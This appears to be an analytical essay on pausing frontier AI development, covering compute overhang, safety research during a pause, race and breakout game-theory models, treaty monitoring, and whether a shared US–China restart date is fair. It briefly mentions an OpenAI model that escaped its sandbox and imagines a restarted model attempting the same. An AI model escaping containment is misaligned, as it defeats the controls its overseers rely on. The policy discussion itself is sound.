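If compute grows a hundredfold, the same pause could be the best option in the table or by far the worst, depending on ζ, whose value nobody knows. The 97% should not be taken literally, because the proportional rule may well fail when developers move ten times as fast. But the break-even value of ζ also drops to about 1.3, so a long pause with a chip boom could backfire even if the link between speed and danger is weaker. Freezing compute would avoid the possible disaster, but also give up the possible gain.

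A lower starting risk makes all the changes smaller but doesn't change their direction. If the risk at full speed were 10% instead of 75%, the one-year pause would either lower it to 8.8% or raise it to 10.8%.

### What could people learn during a pause?

A pause in which researchers learn nothing is an extreme case, and people who want a pause mostly want it for safety research. In Gan's model, what researchers learn reduces the hazard of every later AI model. When safety research gets its usual 5% of compute, a month of it removes 8.3% of all later hazard, and a year removes about 64%. If developers then resumed at their original pace, with no catch-up, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 40%.

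The 40% is an input to the model. The AI Futures Project judged that a system of outside safety reviews would reduce the risk by that much, and Gan chose the monthly learning rate so that a one-year pause would reduce it by the same amount. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces this kind of risk.

The estimated benefit depends on how much compute goes to safety research and how much of what developers learn stays useful. If developers moved all the compute they had used for capability research into safety research during the pause, they would learn about 2.2 times as fast. Resuming at the original pace would then leave a 15% risk. If half of what they learned stopped being useful as models grew stronger, the risk would be about 31%.

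Belrose doubts that researchers could learn much from frozen models, and treats the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as an earlier "pause". Safety researchers had no general-purpose AI to study, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. Belrose thinks this did little good and may have spread misleading ideas, and cites MIRI's admission that its research had failed. In a new pause, Belrose expects safety research to stall again and plausible but false theories to become accepted because no experiment can refute them.

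The comparison is weaker now than it was in 2023. Belrose thought researchers could already align GPT-4 "pretty well", which left little to discover by studying it. In a pause that began in 2027, researchers would have models that can do part of AI research and that sometimes misbehave in ways worth studying, like the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox. If safety research needs realistic systems, as Belrose argues, researchers would have far more to work with than they did before 2020.

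Working with increasingly capable models has limits too. Reed's summary describes an organisation called Resolution that plans to rely on theory, because frontier models are weaker than superintelligence and experiments on them can only approximate it. Even if developers proceed gradually, at some point they have to trust a system more capable than any they have tested.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress moderately before developers have AGI (roughly, AI with general human-level abilities), because researchers do not yet know what the final system will look like. Once they have AGI, they can study it directly and use it to help with the research, so he expects progress to be very fast for some weeks or months, still fast for about a year, and then slower until little more than fundamental research remains. He therefore favours moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before full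 deployment. He recommends short pauses partly because he is weighing the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and hopes that superintelligence could cure ageing and disease. Someone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would wait longer.

If Bostrom is right about the stages, most of the safety learning during a pause comes early, but chips and methods can accumulate for as long as it lasts. A long pause could therefore keep adding to the overhang after safety research had almost stopped producing useful results.

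In Gan's model, waiting for stronger AI before pausing makes the existing AI more dangerous to keep running. If the rate of learning is constant, the best time for a one-year pause is the very beginning. If stronger AI tripled the productivity of safety research and half of the earlier knowledge faded, the best time would move to month 9.2. Even then, the later pause would reduce the risk by only 3 points more than the early one (48 versus 45).

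Governments also need time to prepare. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how fast society should scale up a risky technology, includes the possibility that harms become harder to mitigate as the technology spreads. If so, a month spent writing rules or building safeguards is more useful before the restart than during the rise that follows.

### Does a pause do harm, or only help less than it seems?

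People who warn about overhang may mean that a pause would make the world less safe than no pause, or only that it would help less than its length suggests because developers catch up afterwards. The forum post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* separates these claims and points out that the first needs much more support. For a pause to do harm, most useful safety research must come from studying models close to superhuman ability, and developers must catch up so fast that, at any given level of capability, safety research is further behind than it would have been without a pause.

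Gan's numbers illustrate the weaker claim. After a one-year pause with compute still growing, catch-up leaves safety researchers with 5.2 extra months instead of 12. The formula then gives a 52% probability of catastrophe, compared with 40% if development had resumed at its old pace and 75% with no pause, so catch-up removes about a third of the pause's benefit. If danger per level also grew in proportion to speed, the probability would be about 59%, still well below 75%. Even then, the pause would break even if safety research were only about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes.

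These calculations treat a month spent studying a frozen model as equal to a month spent studying improving ones, which Belrose disputes. The one-year pause adds 12 months with the frozen model, and catch-up then removes about 7 of the 18 months with improving models. For researchers to gain overall, a month with the frozen model has to be worth at least 57% as much as a month with improving ones. A five-year pause adds 60 months with frozen models and removes 8 to 15 with improving ones, depending on how many chips accumulate. The added months need to be worth only 13 to 25% as much on average, but their average value would fall as researchers ran out of things to learn from the same models.

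*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that harm from a faster rise is unlikely. It assumes that the final approach to superintelligence would take perhaps a couple of years without a pause. Researchers would lose much of that time only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most, and the post doubts that they could. That seems right for a short pause, but after a five-year pause the takeoff period could last as little as 3 to 10 months, so the condition is easier to meet than the post suggests. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, report the view that alignment is probably solvable, "but not in three months".

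Months are also an imperfect measure, because AI systems would do much of the safety research after the restart, and the extra chips would let developers run more of these systems. Gan calculates that a developer who had waited a year could follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Carlsmith expects automated safety research to help a lot but thinks the time available for it still matters. A company in a hurry might also spend the extra chips on capability instead.

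The claim that an early pause does harm is most plausible if almost all useful safety research has to happen just below the dangerous level. In Gan's scenario, developers cross the upper half of the capability range in 2.9 months without a pause, and faster after one. Someone who thinks only that stretch matters should therefore expect an early pause to do harm. But even 2.9 months is very little time, so the same belief is also a strong reason to slow development through that stretch, whether or not a pause comes before it.

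## Would a shared restart date set off a race?

A fast rise in capability is more dangerous if developers race through it. A shared restart date would probably cause a rush, because every developer would want to be ready on the day. But AI companies and governments already race without a pause, so they would mostly be resuming an old race under new conditions. Rivals might restart closer together, and some might start early. On the other hand, they would know that nobody else had permission to go first, and inspectors would already be in place.

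Nearly all the evidence comes from game-theory models, which calculate what self-interested players would do given certain payoffs. Researchers choose most of those payoffs by judgement, so the models are better at showing what a race depends on than at predicting one.

### Preparing for the date

Finke warns that if developers are confident that governments won't renew an agreement, they can use the time before it expires to prepare for a bigger effort. A cap on training does not stop a company from ordering chips, building data centres or hiring staff. Governments might then have to extend the limits to cover this preparation, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

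Companies can race to prepare even if the end date is uncertain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that preparing costs a company $10 billion and is worth $40 billion if the pause ends on time, but nothing if governments extend it. Preparing is then worthwhile on average if the chance of an on-time restart exceeds one in four. This holds whatever rivals do, because a company that is ready either gains a lead or avoids falling behind.

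Finke adds that the end of the agreement could become a focal point for groups trying to influence whether it is renewed. Companies that had spent billions preparing for a restart would lobby against an extension, so their preparations would make a restart more likely. Other groups would lobby for an extension, possibly with public support. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

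A developer that has prepared to restart training on the first day can still test each model properly. Whether it does depends on what it would lose by being slower than its rivals.

### When rivals restart level

A pause can narrow the gap between leaders and followers. Under a cap on training, developers below the cap can keep improving until they reach it. A treaty that makes research public, as in Plan A, also gives them access to the leaders' methods. A treaty that stopped everyone's capability research would leave the gap roughly as it was. Finke estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months.

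*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of why a narrow gap between teams could be dangerous. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

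A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. To win, the follower has to cut its own safety level to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). The follower therefore holds back as long as

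s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the follower to undercut it. That level is Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is above 1. The table shows the level for a leader whose advantage shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1 during a pause.

| Enmity | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.5 | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
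| 0.5 | 0% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 50% |

More competitors also raise the risk of disaster when capabilities are public. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. This is a concern for Plan A, which would have dozens of companies near the frontier by the restart.

The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that each team chooses its safety level once and that the more capable team always wins, so a desperate follower never causes a disaster itself. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops both assumptions. In its model, two states can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. The follower waits if the states are only moderately hostile, or if it is too weak to win even by cutting corners. In those cases, the risk of disaster rises if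 the follower catches up. If the states are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, it gambles on using the technology now, and catching up lowers the risk.

The United States and China arguably fit the second description, since they distrust each other and are only months apart. A pause that brought them level could then make the restart safer. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some support for this. In its laboratory game, players who fell behind made more unsafe choices, and players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. People playing for small stakes may not behave like governments, but the result weakens the assumption that a close race is always the worst kind.

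How the followers catch up also matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. In the model, if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace the labs would have chosen together. Real labs publish with delays and keep some work private, but if the sharing continued after the restart, it would still remove much of the reason to race. If it stopped on the restart date, many equally capable developers would suddenly have something to win by being first.

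### Starting before the date

A shared restart date works only if everyone waits for it. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how long two countries would have reason to wait when either could secretly resume training.

The leading country is six months ahead when both pause. If the follower breaks the pause, it advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's methods, which is called diffusion. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first. It contributes less as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to close the six-month gap, even though the leader has stopped.

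During the pause, both countries' capabilities stay frozen while their compute doubles every six months. The later the follower breaks the pause, the faster its research goes and the less time it needs to reach the leader's frozen capabilities. The leader therefore has less time to detect the breakout and react, even though the visible gap in capabilities has not changed.

Gan then asks whether monitoring can deter a breakout at a price both countries would pay. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each, an open race 1.0, a successful breakout 3.2, and waiting while the other country advances 0.6. A country caught in time ends up in the open race. If the chance of being caught is p, breaking out does not pay when

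3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5

This requires p, the chance that inspectors find the breakout, to be at least 32%. A shorter window gives inspectors less time, so the countries need more intensive monitoring to reach 32%. Neither country will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from mutual restraint and an open race.

| Month in which the breakout begins | Months to reach the frozen frontier | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
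|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. Gan calls this limit the agreement's clock. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but the countries would rather race than pay for it.

The date moves a lot when the inputs change:

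| Change to the example | Cooperation remains worthwhile until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs one month to restart after a warning | Month 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never starts |

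Matched safety research helps because it makes mutual restraint safer and therefore more valuable, so both countries will give up more to protect it. In the last row, the follower catches up in 4.4 months because it relies entirely on its own research, which does not slow as the gap closes. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible even in that case, at least at the start.

Compute grows faster in the example than the nine-month doubling that Epoch AI measured, so the response window would probably shrink more slowly than the example suggests. If a treaty stopped compute growth entirely, the window would not shrink. Limits on chip production would therefore make the pause easier to maintain, as well as reduce the jump after it ends.

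Gan presents the payoffs as illustrations and says that some are not based on evidence. The game covers a single round of decisions, with no renegotiation. A country that breaks out cannot change its mind, and inspectors never raise a false alarm. An open race remains a stable outcome even under the agreement, so the calculation shows when cooperation is possible but not that countries would choose it.

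The most questionable assumption is that a follower gains a decisive advantage by passing the frozen frontier. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day passes a leader that waits the full 36 months of a planned pause. But the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses top experts, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster once it restarts. If all that mattered was reaching that level first, this follower would have little to gain from breaking out.

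The example also gives an open race a 40% chance of catastrophe, compared with 80% in the simulation. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than join such a race, so its threat to restart is not believable at first. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race more survivable, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. If the risk without a pause is 25% instead of 75%, cooperation ends almost immediately at the example's monitoring cost, because avoiding the race is worth less. The 18.9-month figure is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

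Still, in the model, a breakout cannot overtake the frozen frontier if the scheduled restart comes first. In a 24-month pause, interpolating between Gan's figures, the restart would come first for breakouts starting from about month 16.5, before the clock runs out at month 18.9. In a five-year pause, Gan's equations imply that the pause is vulnerable from month 18.9 to about month 59. A shared date two years away might therefore help sustain a pause, while one five years away would do little until the last month or two.

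### When everyone knows the last day

A country could also start training a few weeks early to be ahead on the restart date. Knowing the date in advance makes this more tempting, and Gan's game does not include a payoff for such a head start.

Rivals often cooperate because each can punish the other later. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Over a range of moderate risks, the firms can hold each other to a safe pace by threatening to race forever if either speeds up. The threat works as long as each firm gains at least as much from the safe pace as from the race. Fudenberg and Koh designed the model for firms but think it might also apply to the United States and China.

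The threat of ending cooperation works because the firms have no final date. A shared restart date gives countries one, so the threat weakens as the date approaches. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each month of shared restraint is worth 1 to each country and a secret head start is worth 5. With 20 months left, a country that cheats and is caught immediately loses about 20 to gain 5. With four months left, it loses only 4, so it still gains by cheating even if detection is certain.

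Its rival can work this out too. If both expect cooperation to fail four months before the restart date, the prospect of cooperating in those months no longer gives either a reason to comply earlier. The same reasoning then applies to the four months before that, and so on back to the first day. Taken literally, the argument means that no pause with a fixed end could hold.

In practice, the pause would probably hold for much of its term. Governments might extend it, so no one can be certain of the last day until shortly before it arrives. Countries can also punish a cheat without racing. Finke expects damage to a country's reputation to be the main reason to comply, at least while countries still gain from trading with each other, and both reputation and trade outlast the pause. Rivals who expect to keep restraining each other after the restart also have something to lose by cheating. The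 threat of punishment is weakest when everyone expects an all-out race after the restart, so expecting one could help cause early starts.

A large overhang makes the problem worse. Without a pause, Gan's formula gives a takeoff period of 18 months, so a one-month head start covers an eighteenth of it. After a five-year pause in which compute grew a hundredfold, the takeoff period is only 2.9 months, and the same head start covers about a third of it. The cheat could use only the chips it could hide from inspectors, which reduces the gain. Inspectors watching closely could also warn everyone else within days. The others would then probably restart too, in effect making the shared date a few weeks earlier.

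### The race without a pause

The opposing case starts from what developers do now. Gan compares three labs that race with three that follow a common rule on how much compute to spend on capability research. The racing labs complete the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The labs following the rule take 69 months, with about a 4% chance. Because Gan assumes the racing pace, the comparison measures how much a common rule would slow the labs, but doesn't test whether they are racing.

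In the model, the gap has two causes. First, a lab that speeds up improves its own chance of winning the prize but shares the extra danger with the other labs. Second, a lab that slows down alone achieves far less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Both causes apply whether or not there has been a pause.

Current policy leaves both in place. In late September 2026, Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no speed limit and no penalties, and that in the model it does not slow the race. That same month, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and treated AI leadership as a contest with China, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). *What Would Need to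 Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as "fearmongering". Singer thinks Beijing's position could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

A fair test of the starting-gun claim therefore compares the race after a pause with the race that would have happened anyway. The later race could still be worse. In Gan's model, labs race even harder if takeoff is shortened to less than about 13 months and the prize stays the same. A one-year pause during which compute kept growing would shorten takeoff to about 11 months, which suggests that an overhang could strengthen the incentive to race as well as give labs the compute to do so.

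More contenders could have a similar effect. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises existential risk. Once the number of firms passes a threshold, they keep racing even though each expects to lose from the arrival of AGI. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that threshold. Extra chips at the restart would therefore speed up the race without necessarily making it more dangerous.

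A shared date can remove one cause of racing. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is also constrained. If countries restarted at different times, those still waiting would have a reason to break the rules. With one date and working inspections, no country has to wonder whether its rival already has permission to train.

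In Gan's agreement game, though, countries race out of ambition as well as fear. A country that expects its rival to advance prefers racing (a payoff of 1.0) to waiting (0.6). A country that is certain its rival will wait still prefers breaking out (3.2) to mutual restraint (2.5), and only the chance of being caught deters it. After the restart, advancing no longer breaks a rule, so both countries would advance unless something else held them back.

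In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the most capable firm gets ahead of it. Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Suppose also that the hazard rate, which measures the risk of disaster, is constant whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety. The firms always race if the hazard rate is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and a shared safe pace are stable. Above 1, the safe pace remains stable but constant racing does not. If safety advances at nine-tenths of top speed, the two cut-offs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because the firms then gain less from racing.

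In this model, a burst of progress after a pause need not be dangerous at first, because safety research advances during the pause while capability stands still. Firms can then safely move at full speed until capability catches up with safety. If safety advanced at half the firms' old top speed, a five-year pause would build up a lead of 2.5 years' worth of progress. At their old top speed, firms would close that lead in five years, since safety would keep advancing. If an overhang made them ten times as fast, they would close it in about three months. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that everyone knows exactly how far capability can safely advance, which nobody can measure for real AI systems.

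In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a close race helps, unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*. Firms that are level can slow down together, while a leader that slows down gives up its lead. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can observe and respond to each other, whereas the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once.

The two models also differ on whether more information makes a race safer. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and 67% if everyone knows everything. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. If safety advances half as fast as a firm can at full speed, a firm that races unnoticed for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed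 work before its rival can respond. Detecting cheating sooner makes it less attractive, so Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the firms.

Their assumption that rivals can respond fits AI development better, because companies revise their plans continually. It also supports the most promising part of the case for a shared restart. Leicht and Singer describe the science of verification as nascent, and a long pause would force governments to build the inspection teams, chip registers and evaluators' offices they now lack. If these kept working after the restart, rivals could see one another's progress much sooner than they can today and would have a better chance of keeping each other to a safe pace. But inspectors could lose their right of entry at the restart if the whole treaty expired then.

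## Is the same date for everyone fair?

Better monitoring could make a shared restart safer, but rival governments will accept inspectors only if they think the terms are fair. A single date treats every state alike but leaves them in unequal positions, because some would restart with far more compute and better models than others, and most have no frontier developers at all. Writers on AI treaties rarely discuss directly whether the end date is fair, so the arguments on both sides are partly inferences from what they say about safety, secrecy and sovereignty.

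### The case for one date

A shared end date puts every state under the same restrictions for the same length of time, so no state has to keep pausing while a rival legally trains a stronger model. Because no official chooses who resumes training first, there is nobody to lobby, threaten or suspect of bias. Anyone can tell whether the pause is over by checking the date.

Restarting in order of proven safety would require reviewers whom rival states trust, and Carlsmith sees no neutral body that could fill this role. Within one country, a government regulator can read each company's evidence that its next model is safe and keep the details from competitors. But if American developers showed their methods to international reviewers, the US government would assume that the methods would soon reach China, where a secret project could use them. A single date for everyone needs no such reviewers,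 which counts in its favour, though Carlsmith does not argue for a date and prefers approval at each new level of AI development.

Two of Finke's criteria for ending a treaty help explain why states might sign one with a fixed date. Finke rates a fixed time limit high on verifiability and medium on preservation of sovereignty, meaning whether a state keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI's risks and benefits changes. With a fixed limit, a state gives up some freedom for a known period and gets it back without asking permission. A council of experts might make a state keep waiting because of a judgement it disagreed with, and Finke expects this to put some states off signing.

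The weakness of a fixed date is its low accuracy, because the date arrives whether or not anyone has made AI safe. Finke thinks states that feared AI as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s would put accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. A fixed date therefore does worst on the criterion such states should care about most. Equal treatment does not help, because a date that is too early for one state is too early for all of them.

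### Equal dates, unequal compute

Suppose two states restart on the same day with equally capable models, but one has four times as much research compute. In Gan's formula, quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so the state with more compute advances twice as fast at any given level of capability. If the state with less compute needed 18 months to get through the takeoff period, as in Gan's main scenario, the other would need 11.2 months and finish almost seven months earlier.

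When the larger state finishes, the smaller one has done half of the necessary research but has covered only about a quarter of the capability scale, because research speeds up as models improve. The larger state would have AI that surpasses top experts in every field while the smaller one was still in the early stage, when research is slow.

The table, calculated from Gan's formula, shows what happens if both states' compute grows by the same factor during the pause.

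| Growth in compute during the pause | Takeoff period of the larger state | Takeoff period of the smaller state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 months | 18 months |
| 5.6-fold | 5.7 months | 9.9 months |
| 100-fold | 1.5 months | 2.9 months |

In every row, the smaller state is only a quarter of the way up the scale when its rival finishes. The gap between the finishing dates shrinks from almost seven months to about six weeks, but this doesn't bring the states closer to equality, and it leaves the smaller one less time to respond.

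The example leaves out anything the smaller state learns from its rival's work, which would narrow the gap. It also assumes that both states start with equally capable models. If the smaller state was behind before the pause and the treaty kept every state at its existing level, that assumption understates the gap.

A difference in speed could still matter after the takeoff period. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to Plan A, imagines that AI makes the American economy grow by 150% a year and China's by 100%. If the two economies started at the same size, America's would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years. A shared restart date would not affect this gap. Plan A tries to prevent it by confining AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor.

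### How far apart are the United States and China?

American developers have built every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the top American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart in performance, according to Caixin Global (2026), but a small difference in scores can still take months to close. For a restart, the lag in months is more useful because it can be compared directly with the length of the takeoff period.

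The lag may be growing. In November 2026, the United States introduced a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic also tightened their defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that these measures have delayed major Chinese releases, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5. Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, usually goes six months between major releases. It expects this gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that Chinese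 models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

These controls make it harder to claim that a shared date treats everyone alike, because the United States would be partly responsible for China's weak position. If the controls continued during the pause, the United States would be limiting the chips China could have ready when it ended. Chinese negotiators could reasonably refuse to discuss the date without also discussing chips.

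Some American companies, including Anthropic, want a wider gap. Anthropic argues that if the United States and its allies stop distillation and evasion of the export controls, they may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It thinks such a lead would be "enormously advantageous" by 2028 and would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in this policy.

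The gap in compute is harder to estimate. In May 2025, the United States had nearly three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that America has five times as much compute as China. Under Gan's rule, a fivefold advantage would make American research about 2.2 times as fast as Chinese research at the same capability, if each country ran a single project.

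Neither country pools its compute in a single project. *Why America Wins* points out that progress depends on how much compute one project can use. By its figures, which are older, Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. China could narrow the gap or take the lead by pooling its chips more effectively than the United States. A pause would give it time to do so, and a shared end date would then favour the government with more power over its companies.

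Developers need electricity as well as chips. The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of Plan A, notes that China leads in electricity, power plants and transformers. If chips piled up during the pause and electricity became the bottleneck, the restart could favour China more than today's chip counts suggest.

### States with no frontier AI

Most states have no developer that could train frontier models, so they would gain little from permission to do so. But they would share the danger. Finke assumes that AI development puts all of humanity at risk, including people in countries that do none of it.

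They may still have little influence over the date. The members of Finke's example treaty are the NATO countries and China, about 33 of the world's more than 190 states, though Finke expects them to press others to join. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are the first members of the council that runs the agreement. *Introducing Plan A* describes all other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". These countries agree to follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls their inclusion a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, since no other country could do much with AI by itself.

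Full membership would not necessarily let a cautious state delay the restart. If a treaty expires unless all its members agree to extend it, one member that wants to restart can block the extension, but one that wants to wait cannot force it. If the pause continues until all members agree to end it, any one of them can keep it in place. Finke also suggests letting a chosen group of members approve the move to the next phase if unanimity looks too difficult. States without frontier developers would probably be the first left out of that group.

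These states would not all want a later date. Anyone can already download open-weight models, and the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. A pause would delay the next open-weight models, along with any medical or economic benefits. A poor country might accept more risk to get those benefits sooner, or it might want a longer pause because it could not cope with the disruption. Either way, the date matters more to it than the size of its AI industry suggests.

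### Two older ways to handle unequal positions

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave poorer countries more time. A developing country could delay its cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. Later revisions required rich countries to stop nearly all use of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by 1996, and developing countries to do so by 2010. From 1991, a fund financed by rich countries also helped developing countries pay for the switch.

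The equivalent for AI would be to let countries that are behind stop later or restart earlier. Giving some countries extra time was tolerable for the ozone layer because the damage depended on the world's total emissions, and those countries had contributed little. But a single AI project could build a dangerous system, so a country that restarted early could expose everyone to the full risk, even if it had done almost no AI development before.

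Delays also matter more in AI than they did with ozone. Finke describes ozone depletion as slow and roughly linear, and AI development as fast and exponential. A ten-year delay gave nobody a decisive advantage in refrigerators, but Gan's entire takeoff period lasts only 18 months.

The protocol's fund is easier to copy than its deadlines. Countries with frontier AI could give those without it money, access or computing power, while all of them kept the same restart date. Plan A's benefits for observer countries work similarly, compensating them for the risk without giving them a say in it.

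The Washington Naval Treaty handled unequal positions with fixed ratios. Its limits on battleship tonnage gave the United States and Britain 5 tons each for every 3 allowed to Japan, and France and Italy about 1.7 each. An AI treaty could similarly let every country restart on the same day but limit their research compute to agreed ratios.

With a 5-to-3 ratio, the larger state in the earlier example would be about 1.3 times as fast as the smaller one instead of twice as fast. It would finish in 15.3 months, less than three months ahead of the smaller state. But to get from a 4-to-1 ratio to 5-to-3, it would have to take almost three-fifths of its chips off capability research, and inspectors would have to check that it had.

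Ratios also make the inequality explicit. Japan had wanted a larger share, and it later ended the treaty. A ratio for AI could cause similar resentment and would be harder to define. It would depend on the year negotiators chose as the baseline, and a country whose chip supply was recovering from export controls would want a later one. Chips are also harder to compare than battleship tonnage, which was worth roughly the same to every navy, because a chip's value depends on the methods its owner has discovered.

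Gan's agreement game suggests that a lopsided deal would also be less stable. In the main example, each country expects half of the control over what follows a contested race, and cooperation remains worthwhile until month 18.9. If the follower expects only 45%, it gains less from cooperating, and cooperation lasts until month 10.8. At 40%, cooperation lasts less than three months, and at 55%, it lasts until month 25.7. Gan chose these payoffs as illustrations, but they give the leader a selfish reason to care whether its rival thinks the outcome is fair.

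### Would anyone agree to go second?

Staggered restarts would have one clear safety advantage over a shared date. If one developer restarted first, under supervision, the others could watch for unexpected behaviour before training models of the same size. If the first model tried to escape its sandbox, for example, they could hold off. When everyone restarts together, several developers may reach the same dangerous ability within weeks of one another, and the warning from one may come too late for the rest. A supervised first run can't guarantee a warning, though, since a model might behave well until it is much more capable.

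The problem with staggered dates is that whoever restarts first gets a lead. In the two-state example, the larger state would have to wait 11.2 months after the smaller one restarted for both to finish the takeoff period together. That is as long as its entire takeoff would take if they restarted on the same day. The larger state would be behind until the end, relying on a formula's prediction that it would catch up. If the formula overestimates how much extra compute helps, the larger state would finish after its rival.

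An American government that hoped for a lead of a year or two is unlikely to accept that. Letting the United States go first, perhaps because its developers had the most safety experience, would be just as hard for China to accept. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds the same difficulty throughout Plan A, which describes how the two countries would monitor each other but not how they would settle disagreements. In the scenario, when they disagree about a risky Chinese discovery, their presidents threaten and yell at each other until they reach a bargain. The critique argues that each country would probably reject any decision rule the other accepted, and that neither would want to give third countries the deciding vote.

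In the comments, a member of the AI Futures Project said the loose arrangement was still much better than no deal, and invited proposals for a better one. A shared date would at least settle who restarts when before the pause begins, while neither side knows exactly how strong it will be at the end.

A shared restart date would not affect the leading and trailing countries equally. *Introducing Plan A* has both countries raise the limit on AI capability at the same time and the same rate, and Alexander notes that China, currently behind, would gain from an enforced tie. The leader might therefore demand something in return. Two treaties with the same restart date could also divide the advantage very differently. Carlsmith distinguishes between freezing everyone in place, which would preserve the lead, and sharing the leader's methods, which would largely cancel it. Carlsmith thinks the leading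 country's security officials would find sharing very hard to accept.

The objection to staggering is much weaker if no single country goes first. A joint international project could restart first, so that everyone shared the early warning and the lead. But Finke rates such a project low on sovereignty and precedent, and thinks it might need more international coordination than governments have ever achieved. It would also need trusted reviewers, which a shared date makes unnecessary.

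### Fair rules and fair results

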